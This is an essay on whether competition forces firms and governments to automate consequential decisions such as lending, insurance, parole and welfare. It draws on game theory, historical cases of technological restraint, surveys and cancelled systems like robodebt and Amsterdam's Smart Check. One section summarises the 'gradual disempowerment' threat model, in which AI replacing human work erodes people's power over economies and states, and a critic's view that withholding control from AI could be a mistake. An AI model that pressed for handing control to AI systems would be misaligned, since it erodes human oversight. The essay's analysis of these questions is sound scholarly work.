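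Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of *p* on any lender that automates. Automating then earns 14 − *p* if the rival keeps human decisions and 7 − *p* if the rival automates too. Keeping human decisions still earns 10 and 4, so it is better in the first case if *p* is more than 4 and in the second if *p* is more than 3. A penalty above 4 therefore makes keeping human decisions the better choice whatever the rival does. Both lenders then keep their officers, earn 10 instead of 7 and never pay the penalty, so they might lobby for it.

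If the penalty is slightly too small, one lender will likely automate while the other does not. With a penalty of 3.5, a lender facing a human rival earns 10.5 by automating and 10 by not automating. Against an automated rival, it earns 3.5 by automating and 4 by not automating. Each lender therefore wants to do the opposite of the other. If the regulator catches only one automated lender in four, the fine has to exceed 16 to deter a lender that cares about its average profit.

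The lenders might also manage without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each keeps human decisions as long as the other does, but automates for good once the other has automated. Let *d* be the value a lender puts on a unit of next year's profit relative to a unit of profit now. Keeping human decisions for ever is worth 10/(1 − *d*), and automating today is worth 14 + 7*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping human decisions is at least as good when *d* is 4/7 or more, as it would be for most established firms. But fifty lenders would find it much harder to watch one another, and a newcomer with no officers to lose has little reason to join in.

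The table leaves out the effect on borrowers. If profits fall from 10 to 7 because lenders pass their savings on as lower interest rates, borrowers gain from the competition to automate. A regulator would have to weigh that gain against the harm to people whom the software wrongly refuses.

The argument from competition also assumes that automation saves money. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, doubted this for AI in general, citing a report in *The Economist* that the technology had so far made almost no economic impact. But that report dates from July 2024, so it is a poor guide to today's systems, and an average over a whole economy is little help in estimating one lender's costs. A firm would do better to measure its own savings before concluding that it has no choice.

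### Who pushes people through the door?

Historians of technology have argued about a larger version of the lenders' problem. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cites Alex Roland's point in *War and Technology* that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. They have a choice both when they invent something and when they adopt it.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe accepts that technology only creates options, but thinks that military and economic competition forces people to take them. He developed this view as an academic, in work that led to a 2015 article on technological determinism, and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he worked for Google DeepMind. Earlier theorists, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, had written as though technology had a will of its own. Their critics, the social constructivists, studied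 inventions closely and found only people with ideas and interests, making decisions that could have gone differently.

Dafoe thinks the critics were right about the details but too quick to dismiss the large patterns. He compares them to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The colleague cannot explain the pattern, but it is real. Dafoe explains the patterns in technology by selection. A community may choose any way of living, but it needs resources to keep going. If another group gains an advantage from a new technology, the community must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. People often adapt before they are forced to, because they can see this coming.

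His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. As he tells it, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the skill. Japan stayed feudal for some two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn every Western industrial skill, and within decades it was a great power.

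In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas uses the same history on the other side of the argument, listing the shoguns' restrictions on firearms among the cases in which people held a technology back. Both uses seem fair, because Dafoe is explaining what happens over centuries, while two hundred years would be long enough for a government that wants to keep software out of parole hearings.

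Japan abandoned its restraint when Perry's cannon threatened the state, and nothing comparable threatens a country whose parole boards rely on psychiatrists. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, made a similar point about Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not choose its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still drives reform. He also gave an example of cost pressure from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, but adopted a national grid once the extra cost became too great.

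This kind of competition therefore affects some consequential domains much more than others. The arms race argument is strong for lenders, insurers and private employers, whose rivals can take their customers, and for armies, which have enemies. Courts and welfare offices have no such competitors. They may face pressure, sometimes severe, from a finance ministry that wants cheaper decisions, but a legislature can vote to pay for caseworkers without the risk that another country's welfare office will put its own out of business.

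### If the rule-makers lose their power

In the invented example, somebody outside the market sets the penalty. *Gradual Disempowerment* largely argues that such outsiders may lose the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways people keep economies and governments serving human interests. Some are deliberate, such as voting, striking and boycotting. Others work without anyone intending them, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of national income, and payments for labour about 60 per cent.

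If AI systems replaced most human work, including the thinking, people would lose much of the influence they have as workers and taxpayers. A strike achieves little when the employer has machines that can do the job. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that had profited from replacing people could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Kulveit and his co-authors call this gradual disempowerment, because it could happen without a sudden machine revolt. They think it could become irreversible, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

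If this argument holds for the lenders, they would use their profits to fund a campaign against the penalty, and it would either never be imposed or not last.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its writer calls very rough, replies that losing wages is not the same as losing power. People would still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax any money that AI systems somehow earned for themselves. The writer also thinks cooperation would be easier than the paper suggests, because there are few leading states and large AI companies, and they meet repeatedly, which can make it worthwhile to hold back, as it did for the patient lenders. Slow change would also give people time to see the problem and respond.

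The critic concedes, however, that most people could lose their influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs. This is a problem for anyone who relies on regulation, because a small group that owned the automated lenders could agree among themselves but would have no reason to agree on a penalty. Ownership also protects people less than it seems to if it depends on a state that no longer needs the owners' labour or votes.

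A more basic disagreement is whether handing over decisions is bad at all. The critic thinks that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that withholding control from AI systems whose goals reliably matched people's could be a grave mistake. Moor would have asked how anyone had established that the machines were competent, and Susienka's objection would apply even if their competence had been established.

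Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the forecast too deterministic. He objects that Kulveit and his co-authors include every kind of feedback that would speed the process up and none that would slow it down, so the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a little unfair, because they do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that pressure in one part of society would weaken resistance in the others. But they support that answer mainly by describing incentives, and Jedlička is right that people have often fought over new technologies instead of accepting them.

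The argument also concerns machines that can do nearly all human mental work better than people. A lender's scoring program or a court's risk tool can do far less. Legislatures that still depend on voters and workers can regulate both, and if Kulveit and his co-authors are right, those legislatures have a reason to do it early.

### Technologies that people left alone

If valuable technologies spread no matter what anyone does, it should be hard to find one that people didn't use even though they could have profited greatly from it. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up for ethical reasons or because it would have harmed others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three of these cases.

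The three examples are geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering is deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In a human challenge trial, researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The figures come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are estimates to the nearest power of ten.

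| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, especially after accidents |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards had little to gain by approving them |

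These numbers are rough. AI Impacts' summary of the cases, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives the number of lives lost for lack of challenge trials only as "many thousands". Even so, the sums are far larger than anything a single lender could save.

The restraint had several sources. Social norms were powerful when backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have lost its standing among doctors as well as its licence to sell. Scientists had unusual influence early on. Few climate researchers would work on geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Memorable disasters also helped. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American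 researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

Officials' incentives mattered too, because regulators are blamed for approving something dangerous but rarely for rejecting something useful. Restraint also tended to reinforce itself. Nuclear power stations had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction from about 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn, so nuclear power stayed expensive and fewer people wanted it.

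AI Impacts does not claim that all this restraint was wise, and its summary describes public support for present nuclear safety rules as gravely mistaken. It also acknowledges that much of the value in its cases would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how strongly any particular company was tempted. A vaccine maker would not have earned most of the trillions that an earlier end to the pandemic was worth. A lender that automates, by contrast, keeps the savings on wages unless competition takes them away.

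Maas offers a much longer list of technologies that states have given up. Between 31 and 38 states have considered or begun a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave it up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radioactive "death dust" as a weapon. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. He thinks people underestimate how common such cases are because failures of arms control are much better known than weapons that were never built.

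He also warns against reading too much into the list. Some of these projects ended because they cost too much or seemed unlikely to work, and others because of bureaucratic quarrels. Only a few reflect real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. A list of successful restraint also doesn't show how often restraint fails. The cases refute the claim that every useful technology spreads regardless, but nobody can use them to calculate the odds for the next one.

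### Is software different?

A lending program is harder to detect than a nuclear power station, which nobody can build unnoticed. AI Impacts makes the same point about training AI systems, since the data centres used for it look much like the ones that update a search engine. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a project needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. AI has many profitable products, and thousands of organisations work on it.

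This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stop people from writing software that scores loan applicants. A regulator could more easily stop a bank from using it to refuse loans, because the institutions that make such decisions are much easier to find than the programmers. Banks need licences, hospitals employ registered doctors, and courts have to publish their judgments. An applicant who is refused a loan also knows that she has been refused, even if she cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

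Challenge trials are the most instructive of the three cases. They don't require rare materials or huge facilities, and researchers have long known how to run them. Yet AI Impacts counts only about 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018, a figure it treats as a minimum, compared with 6,000 trials of treatments and vaccines for COVID-19 alone. Review boards could restrain challenge trials because medical researchers work in institutions that need the boards' approval and care about their reputations.

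The comparison is limited because a lender can slide from taking a computer's advice to letting it decide without noticing, whereas a researcher cannot infect a volunteer by accident. The lender can also conceal the change, because an officer who signs whatever the computer recommends leaves the same paperwork as one who thinks about each case. A review board that wanted to prevent automated decisions would have to examine how people work as well as which systems they buy.

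### Can the prediction make itself true?

The belief that competition forces everyone to automate may itself add to the pressure. Eisikovits points out that companies selling AI have an interest in seeming unstoppable, because they make money when it is adopted. Customers who think they will soon have no choice have little reason to wait. The companies could still be right, but buyers should check the claim that adoption is inevitable rather than treat it as a neutral forecast.

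The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that becomes true because people hold it. Jedlička gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

Competition does not always make automation inevitable in this way. In the two lenders' original market, automating is the better choice for each lender whatever it believes about the other. But suppose, still with invented numbers, that a lender that automates alone attracts an investigation that costs it 5, while the authorities give up once both lenders have automated. A lone automated lender now earns 9 instead of 14, and the other figures stay the same.

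A lender that expects its rival to keep human decisions will keep them too, because it gets 10 instead of 9. A lender that expects its rival to automate will also automate, because it gets 7 instead of 4. If it thinks its rival will automate with probability *q*, it can expect 10 − 6*q* from keeping human decisions and 9 − 2*q* from automating, so automating is better when *q* is above one quarter. If a salesman persuades each lender that the other is even 30 per cent likely to automate, both will therefore automate, and each will get 7 when it could have had 10.

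A salesman's prediction that every firm will automate has the most influence in markets where automating first hurts a firm but automating last hurts it more. Such markets may well be common, since authorities find it easier to punish one firm than a whole industry. The prediction can also come true because people stop training for the work. A student who expects software to judge every loan in ten years has little reason to become a loan officer, and if enough students agree with her, lenders will have to rely on the software.

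Beliefs can hold technology back in the same way. Maas reports that nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but false belief that Parliament had outlawed them. A forecast can also prove wrong because it prompts people to resist what it predicts. Kulveit and his co-authors describe human disempowerment in the hope that somebody will prevent it.

Some scholars object to talk of inevitability for political reasons. Dotson (2015), writing about how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory, sees an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. If an outcome is certain, there is no point in asking voters about it. Dafoe answered a similar complaint in his interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that he does not want to give people who hope to shape history a naive idea of what is possible, because they may waste their effort where the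 system resists with equal force.

Dafoe's advice is sound where someone has shown that the system pushes back. It doesn't support a general claim that AI is coming to every school, court and clinic, which is the kind of claim Eisikovits attacks. He gives the example of smartphones. For about 15 years, Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life, even for children. Then evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health began to appear, and school districts across the country started to ban phones.

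The school bans restricted where phones were allowed without getting rid of phones altogether. A rule that kept automated decisions out of parole hearings would likewise only need to restrict where the technology is used. However, schools could ban phones more easily than lenders could give up automated decisions, because a school that bans phones does not go bankrupt when another school allows them. Eisikovits also does not measure to what extent talk of inevitability delayed the bans, so the size of its effect remains a guess.

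### How long does public objection last?

Even without regulation, automating could become less profitable for a lender if enough customers refused to deal with a machine. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reported nine studies of whether people object to machines deciding matters of life, death and liberty.

For the first study, researchers recruited about 240 people online from the United States and Canada. Everyone read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read about a new car in which a human driver would make these decisions, and half about one in which a computer program would. They rated how far they agreed that this was appropriate, that the driver or program should decide, and that it should be forbidden. On a 1-to-5 scale of acceptability, the human driver averaged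 4.33 and the program 2.80.

That is a very large gap, about 1.6 standard deviations. But 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, and answers about the program varied widely. People strongly preferred a human driver, though on average they were closer to undecided about the program than to wanting it banned.

The other studies found the same preference in decisions about parole, medicine and military action. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. It persisted even when the researchers told people that the machine's decision had turned out well, so evidence like Meehl's that formulas match or beat experts may not be enough to win people over. This persistence also suggests that many people partly share Susienka's view that the right result is not all that matters, although a widely shared feeling can still be mistaken.

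Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling did not help. Making it seem more expert helped only when they made its superiority especially obvious. People objected less when the machine only gave advice and a human made the final decision. An organisation could take advantage of this by describing its system as decision support, even if its staff nearly always follow the advice.

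These experiments measured opinion at one time, so they cannot show whether the objection lasts. They also took place before millions of people had held long conversations with chatbots. If people distrusted machines for seeming mindless, a program that can discuss a patient's fears may seem much less objectionable today. But people who know such programs well may have found new reasons for distrust. To find out, researchers would have to ask similar groups the same questions over many years.

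Saying that you object to automated decisions is in any case different from refusing them. Someone who dislikes automated lending can take her business elsewhere only if she knows that a machine decides and another lender still has people decide. Colin Allen learned why the pump had rejected his card only because he phoned the company. Once both lenders in the invented market have automated, neither loses a disapproving borrower's business unless she gives up borrowing.

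The historical cases suggest that public objection lasts longest when it leads to a lasting institution. Early challenge trials caused a public backlash, and in 1974 the National Research Act established review boards in the United States. Almost half a century later, despite the urgency of the pandemic, nobody ran a challenge trial for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

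## How far have automated decisions spread, and how many have been withdrawn?

Two surveys of employers and insurers published in 2025 found that most firms use software in their decisions. One of them, covering American health insurers, also asked how often the software decides alone, and most of the insurers that answered said it never does. If competition forced everyone to automate, employers and insurers should by now have handed many of their decisions to machines.

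### Employers

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that studies economic policy, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, the use of technology to do all or part of a manager's traditional work. The survey listed 15 tools. Some instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts, and others monitor or evaluate them.

| | Firms with at least one tool | Firms with tools that evaluate workers |
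|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 11% |

These figures combine tools that support decisions, tools that make them, and some that do neither. A firm counts as a user even if its software only records working hours. Tools that penalise poor performance come much closer to making consequential decisions, though even these may only advise a manager. The OECD puts their adoption at 14 per cent across all six countries, compared with 23 per cent for tools that reward good performance.

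A news report, *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025), gives a much lower figure than the OECD's 79 per cent. The difference may be partly because the lower figure covers only workplaces that use algorithms or AI to make decisions that affect staff.

Firms that had adopted none of the OECD's 15 tools most often gave cost as the reason. In the four European countries and Japan, the next most common reason was resistance from staff, followed by concern for workers. Some firms therefore resisted whatever competitive pressure they faced to adopt the tools, partly because their employees objected. The survey was conducted only once, so it doesn't show how long they will continue to resist.

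About 60 per cent of managers who used the tools thought their decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, raised by 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong. These managers therefore doubted that their firms met Alrawashdeh's condition that somebody accept responsibility for each decision.

### Health insurers

American health insurers often pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first, which they call prior authorisation. A refusal can come close to the case that worried Allen and his co-authors, in which an automated system denies someone a life-saving operation.

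In October 2024, insurance regulators in 16 states wrote to the larger health insurers to ask how they used AI, and 93 companies replied. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners analysed the replies and reported in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* that 84 per cent of the companies were using AI. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a summary for his fellow regulators, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys (2025), explains that the survey's broad definition of AI deliberately included generalised linear models, a standard family of statistical formulas.

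The answers about prior authorisation are more informative. The table covers the 76 companies that sell policies to individuals.

| Use of AI | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| To determine whether a treatment needs prior authorisation | 26 | 7 |
| To review requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| To review requests for denial | 9 | 4 |

The NAIC's executive summary says that 12 per cent of companies use AI to deny prior authorisations. That figure counts nine of 76 companies, but five of the nine were still doing research. Only four, or about 5 per cent of the 76, had a system in production.

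Even those four may not let software refuse anyone. Several insurers told the regulators that a person makes every denial, and some said that their contractors may automate approvals but not refusals. One contractor's software compares a request with past cases that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the treatment is medically necessary, and approves the request if the probability is high enough. These approvals are automated decisions, but a wrong one usually means that the insurer pays for an unnecessary treatment, whereas a wrong refusal may leave a patient without treatment she needs.

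The regulators also asked each company what share of its AI processes act without human intervention, what share suggest an answer to a person, and what share only supply information. Of the 84 companies that answered, 54 said that none of their processes were fully automated, 27 put the share at 5 per cent or less, one said 20 per cent, and two said 75 per cent. The question was hard to answer; one insurer called it "very poorly worded" and asked whether it covered the spelling suggestions in Outlook.

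Companies may well describe themselves to their regulators in the best light, although the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance with the law. An insurer may also say that its staff make the decisions even if they nearly always accept the machine's suggestion. The answers were due in January 2025, so they probably understate how much insurers automate now. Still, the survey suggests that these companies had automated the harmful half of the decision much less than the harmless half.

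Competition had also not led some of the companies to use AI. None had put AI into production to calculate premiums. Seven of the 93 had no plans to use or explore AI, and their most common stated reason was that they saw no compelling business case.

### Public services

Neither survey covers lending, hiring, the courts or governments. For welfare, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a nonprofit, which counted at least 11 cases of American state governments using algorithms to help distribute benefits. The count does not separate systems that advise officials from systems that decide.

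Governments seldom publish better figures. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that governments usually don't even tell the public where they use such systems. The Netherlands has a national register of algorithms, but a state commission on discrimination has complained that citizens often don't know the government is profiling them (NL Times).

Redden and her co-authors at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, looked for systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They counted any technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making, so their total includes decision support as well as automated decisions.

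They found 61 cases. Between February and September 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners in each country for examples, and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They also studied 12 of the cases closely and interviewed 23 people.

Thirty-three of the 61 were in North America, 11 in continental Europe, ten in the United Kingdom and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Thirty-two concerned policing and law, often involving facial recognition. Twelve concerned welfare and benefit fraud, five child protection and four education.

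Of the 61, 31 were systems already in use. Governments dropped nine others after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, although they suspect that police in some of those places had already tried the technology.

### Why governments gave them up

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each cancellation. Most cases had more than one.

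| Factor | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
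| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common factor in withdrawals was doubt about whether the system did its job. We can learn little from such cases about whether a government would give up a system that worked, because a better system would meet the objection. An agency that stopped using a poor fraud detector could buy a good one next year without contradicting itself. But officials may prefer saying that a system was ineffective to admitting that campaigners forced them to drop it, so the reasons on record may understate the effect of protest.

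"Legal action" covers more than lawsuits. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing (software that forecasts crime) after civil society groups there had campaigned for years. Other cases included class actions by people a system had harmed, suits by unions and civil liberties groups, and a formal complaint by an information commissioner. Those who sued argued, among other things, that a system made too many errors, denied people due process or broke data protection law.

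Withdrawals often began with press reports, because many people learned that a system existed only when they read about it. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. In Canada, media reports about Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, led the privacy commissioners to investigate. The company then told them it would stop offering the service there.

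These counts probably exaggerate the role of the press, though. The researchers found many of their cases through news reports, so they could easily have missed cancellations that nobody contested, such as when an agency quietly let a contract lapse.

### Why 61 cancellations do not give a rate

We cannot say how likely a government is to withdraw an automated system once it has one, because we know neither how many systems governments have tried nor how many they have cancelled.

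Suppose that governments in these countries had tried *N* systems, and that a share *f* of all cancellations became public. The rate of cancellation would then be

61 / (*f* × *N*)

If every cancellation became public, the rate would be about 3 per cent with *N* at 2,000 and about 30 per cent with *N* at 200. If *N* were 2,000 and only a quarter of cancellations became public, it would be about 12 per cent. These values of *N* and *f* are invented, but nothing in the study rules them out. The 18 bans add to the uncertainty, because a city that bans a technology it has never used increases the number of cancellations but not the number of systems.

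For the same reason, the 33 North American cases don't show that North Americans resist more successfully than Europeans. North America may have had more systems to cancel, or more reporters looking for them.

Policing accounts for more than half of the cancellations, and health for only one. This could mean that police software is worse, that people object to it more, or that the police bought more of it, so we can't use these counts to compare fields either.

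Registers would help, and Redden and colleagues recommend that every level of government contribute to one. But a register has to stay accurate after a system ends. The Dutch register's entry for a cancelled Amsterdam welfare tool, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the tool as out of use. Even after an update in September 2025, the entry still contained the claims that the tool treats different groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, although the city had found otherwise in 2023.

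### Robodebt

Australia's Online Compliance Intervention, known as robodebt, shows how long a harmful system can stay in use after its faults are discovered. It automatically matched records to find people the government had overpaid in benefits, but the matching was error-prone and wrongly identified thousands of people as owing money.

The government also made the people it accused of receiving too much prove that they had not, where previously it had to prove that they had. Redden and colleagues describe these people as guilty until they proved themselves innocent. Many had little money or time to do so.

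This reversal matters more when accusations are automated. A caseworker who has to prove each debt can pursue only so many people, and each mistake makes some work for her. Software can produce more accusations with almost no extra effort, and if the accused person has to do the checking, mistakes also make little work for the agency, so it has less reason to notice them.

Robodebt lasted nearly four years, from 2016 to 2019 according to the study. Legal challenges eventually stopped it, well after journalists, campaigners and the government's own reviewers had made the harm clear. A similar system in Michigan, MiDAS, automated accusations of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, the state falsely accused 40,000 people. Wrongful accusations in Australia and Michigan led to bankruptcies, illness and family breakdown.

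Among the cases that Redden and her co-authors studied closely, it was not unusual for a system to be used for four years before it was withdrawn. Police in Durham, in northern England, stopped using the Harm Risk Assessment Tool after about four years, and the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing program, after about 11.

Cancelling a system after years of delay can't undo all the harm it has done. A successful lawsuit may return someone's money, but it comes too late for a family that has already broken up. Resistance that takes several years to work is therefore a poor substitute for testing a system before using it on people.

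### Smart Check

Amsterdam did test its system first. Until 2007 the city visited every welfare applicant at home, and it had also used a program called the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. When the city began to design Smart Check in 2019, officials hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them more fairly.

They had good reason to be careful, because it emerged that year that the national government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021.

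In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each new application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank records or summon the applicant to city hall, and sometimes visits her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

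The program gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and whether she had received benefits before. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can indirectly reveal someone's ethnic group. They chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to understand and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

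The city classed Smart Check as decision support. According to the system's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a marked application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide whether to pay the benefit. Staff would also receive training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

#### Choosing a kind of fairness

The designers had to decide what counted as treating two groups equally. The city gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The group's analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, compares several definitions of equal treatment. These are the figures for the first version of the model.

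| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. This is the mathematical conflict that Wang and colleagues describe. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

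The first model failed by that measure. The team ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff check the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

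The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among people who had not deserved it. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

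In Moor's terms, Smart Check was at most an implicit ethical agent. Its designers adjusted the data for fairness, but the program only calculated scores.

#### The objections and the pilot

Some people opposed even a fairer version. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, met city staff three times, and its comments led the designers to drop age and several other characteristics. In March 2022 it still asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought officials had followed every recommendation for responsible AI but were still doing something "fundamentally a bad idea".

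The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The register dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

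The model greatly overestimated how many people deserved investigation because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved it, whereas caseworkers normally flag about 7 per cent of people. The city could have corrected this by raising the score needed for a flag. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. If the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap of 18 or more about one time in six. A pilot of this size can detect a large bias but can't reliably measure a moderate one. The same uncertainty applied to the earlier tests that had seemed to show the problem was solved.

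#### Who stopped it, and what came next

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a system with so much bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

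Work on Smart Check had lasted about four years before that decision, roughly as long as robodebt operated, but the system screened real applicants for only a few months. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte. One council member wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to welfare recipients.

Caseworkers took over again, even though Amsterdam had found bias against women and Dutch nationals in their work. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complained that going back to the old process was "a bit like no decision".

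I think Berkers is right that the city owed applicants a remedy for the bias it had found, but keeping Smart Check would not have provided one. In the pilot, the model had much the same bias as the caseworkers and flagged more people. It would have been better to stop the pilot and then correct the caseworkers' bias, for instance by having a second person check a sample of their flags.

### Stopping a system and stopping the practice

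These cases show that an automated system can be stopped even when a government wants it. Governments have withdrawn systems at every stage, for reasons ranging from a lost lawsuit to a disappointing test.

Ending the use of automated decisions is much harder than withdrawing a single program. Amsterdam gave up the Fraud Scorecard but also built Smart Check, which used better statistics for a similar purpose. Rotterdam suspended its own welfare fraud model, and in 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting benefit fraud. Each of these decisions removed one program but left officials elsewhere free to try another.

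The city bans on facial recognition are more ambitious because they forbid a kind of technology, not just one company's product. But they apply only within the city, and a later council can repeal them. Amsterdam's promise is weaker than these bans. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but he also wondered whether it was simply too early. Officials who think the technology came too early may well try it again later.

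Even prominent critics doubt that governments will give up automated decisions altogether. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, said in 2019 that humankind was moving "perhaps inexorably" towards a digital welfare state, and he wanted it to change course to avoid a "digital welfare dystopia". De Zwart suggested one way to do so when he asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

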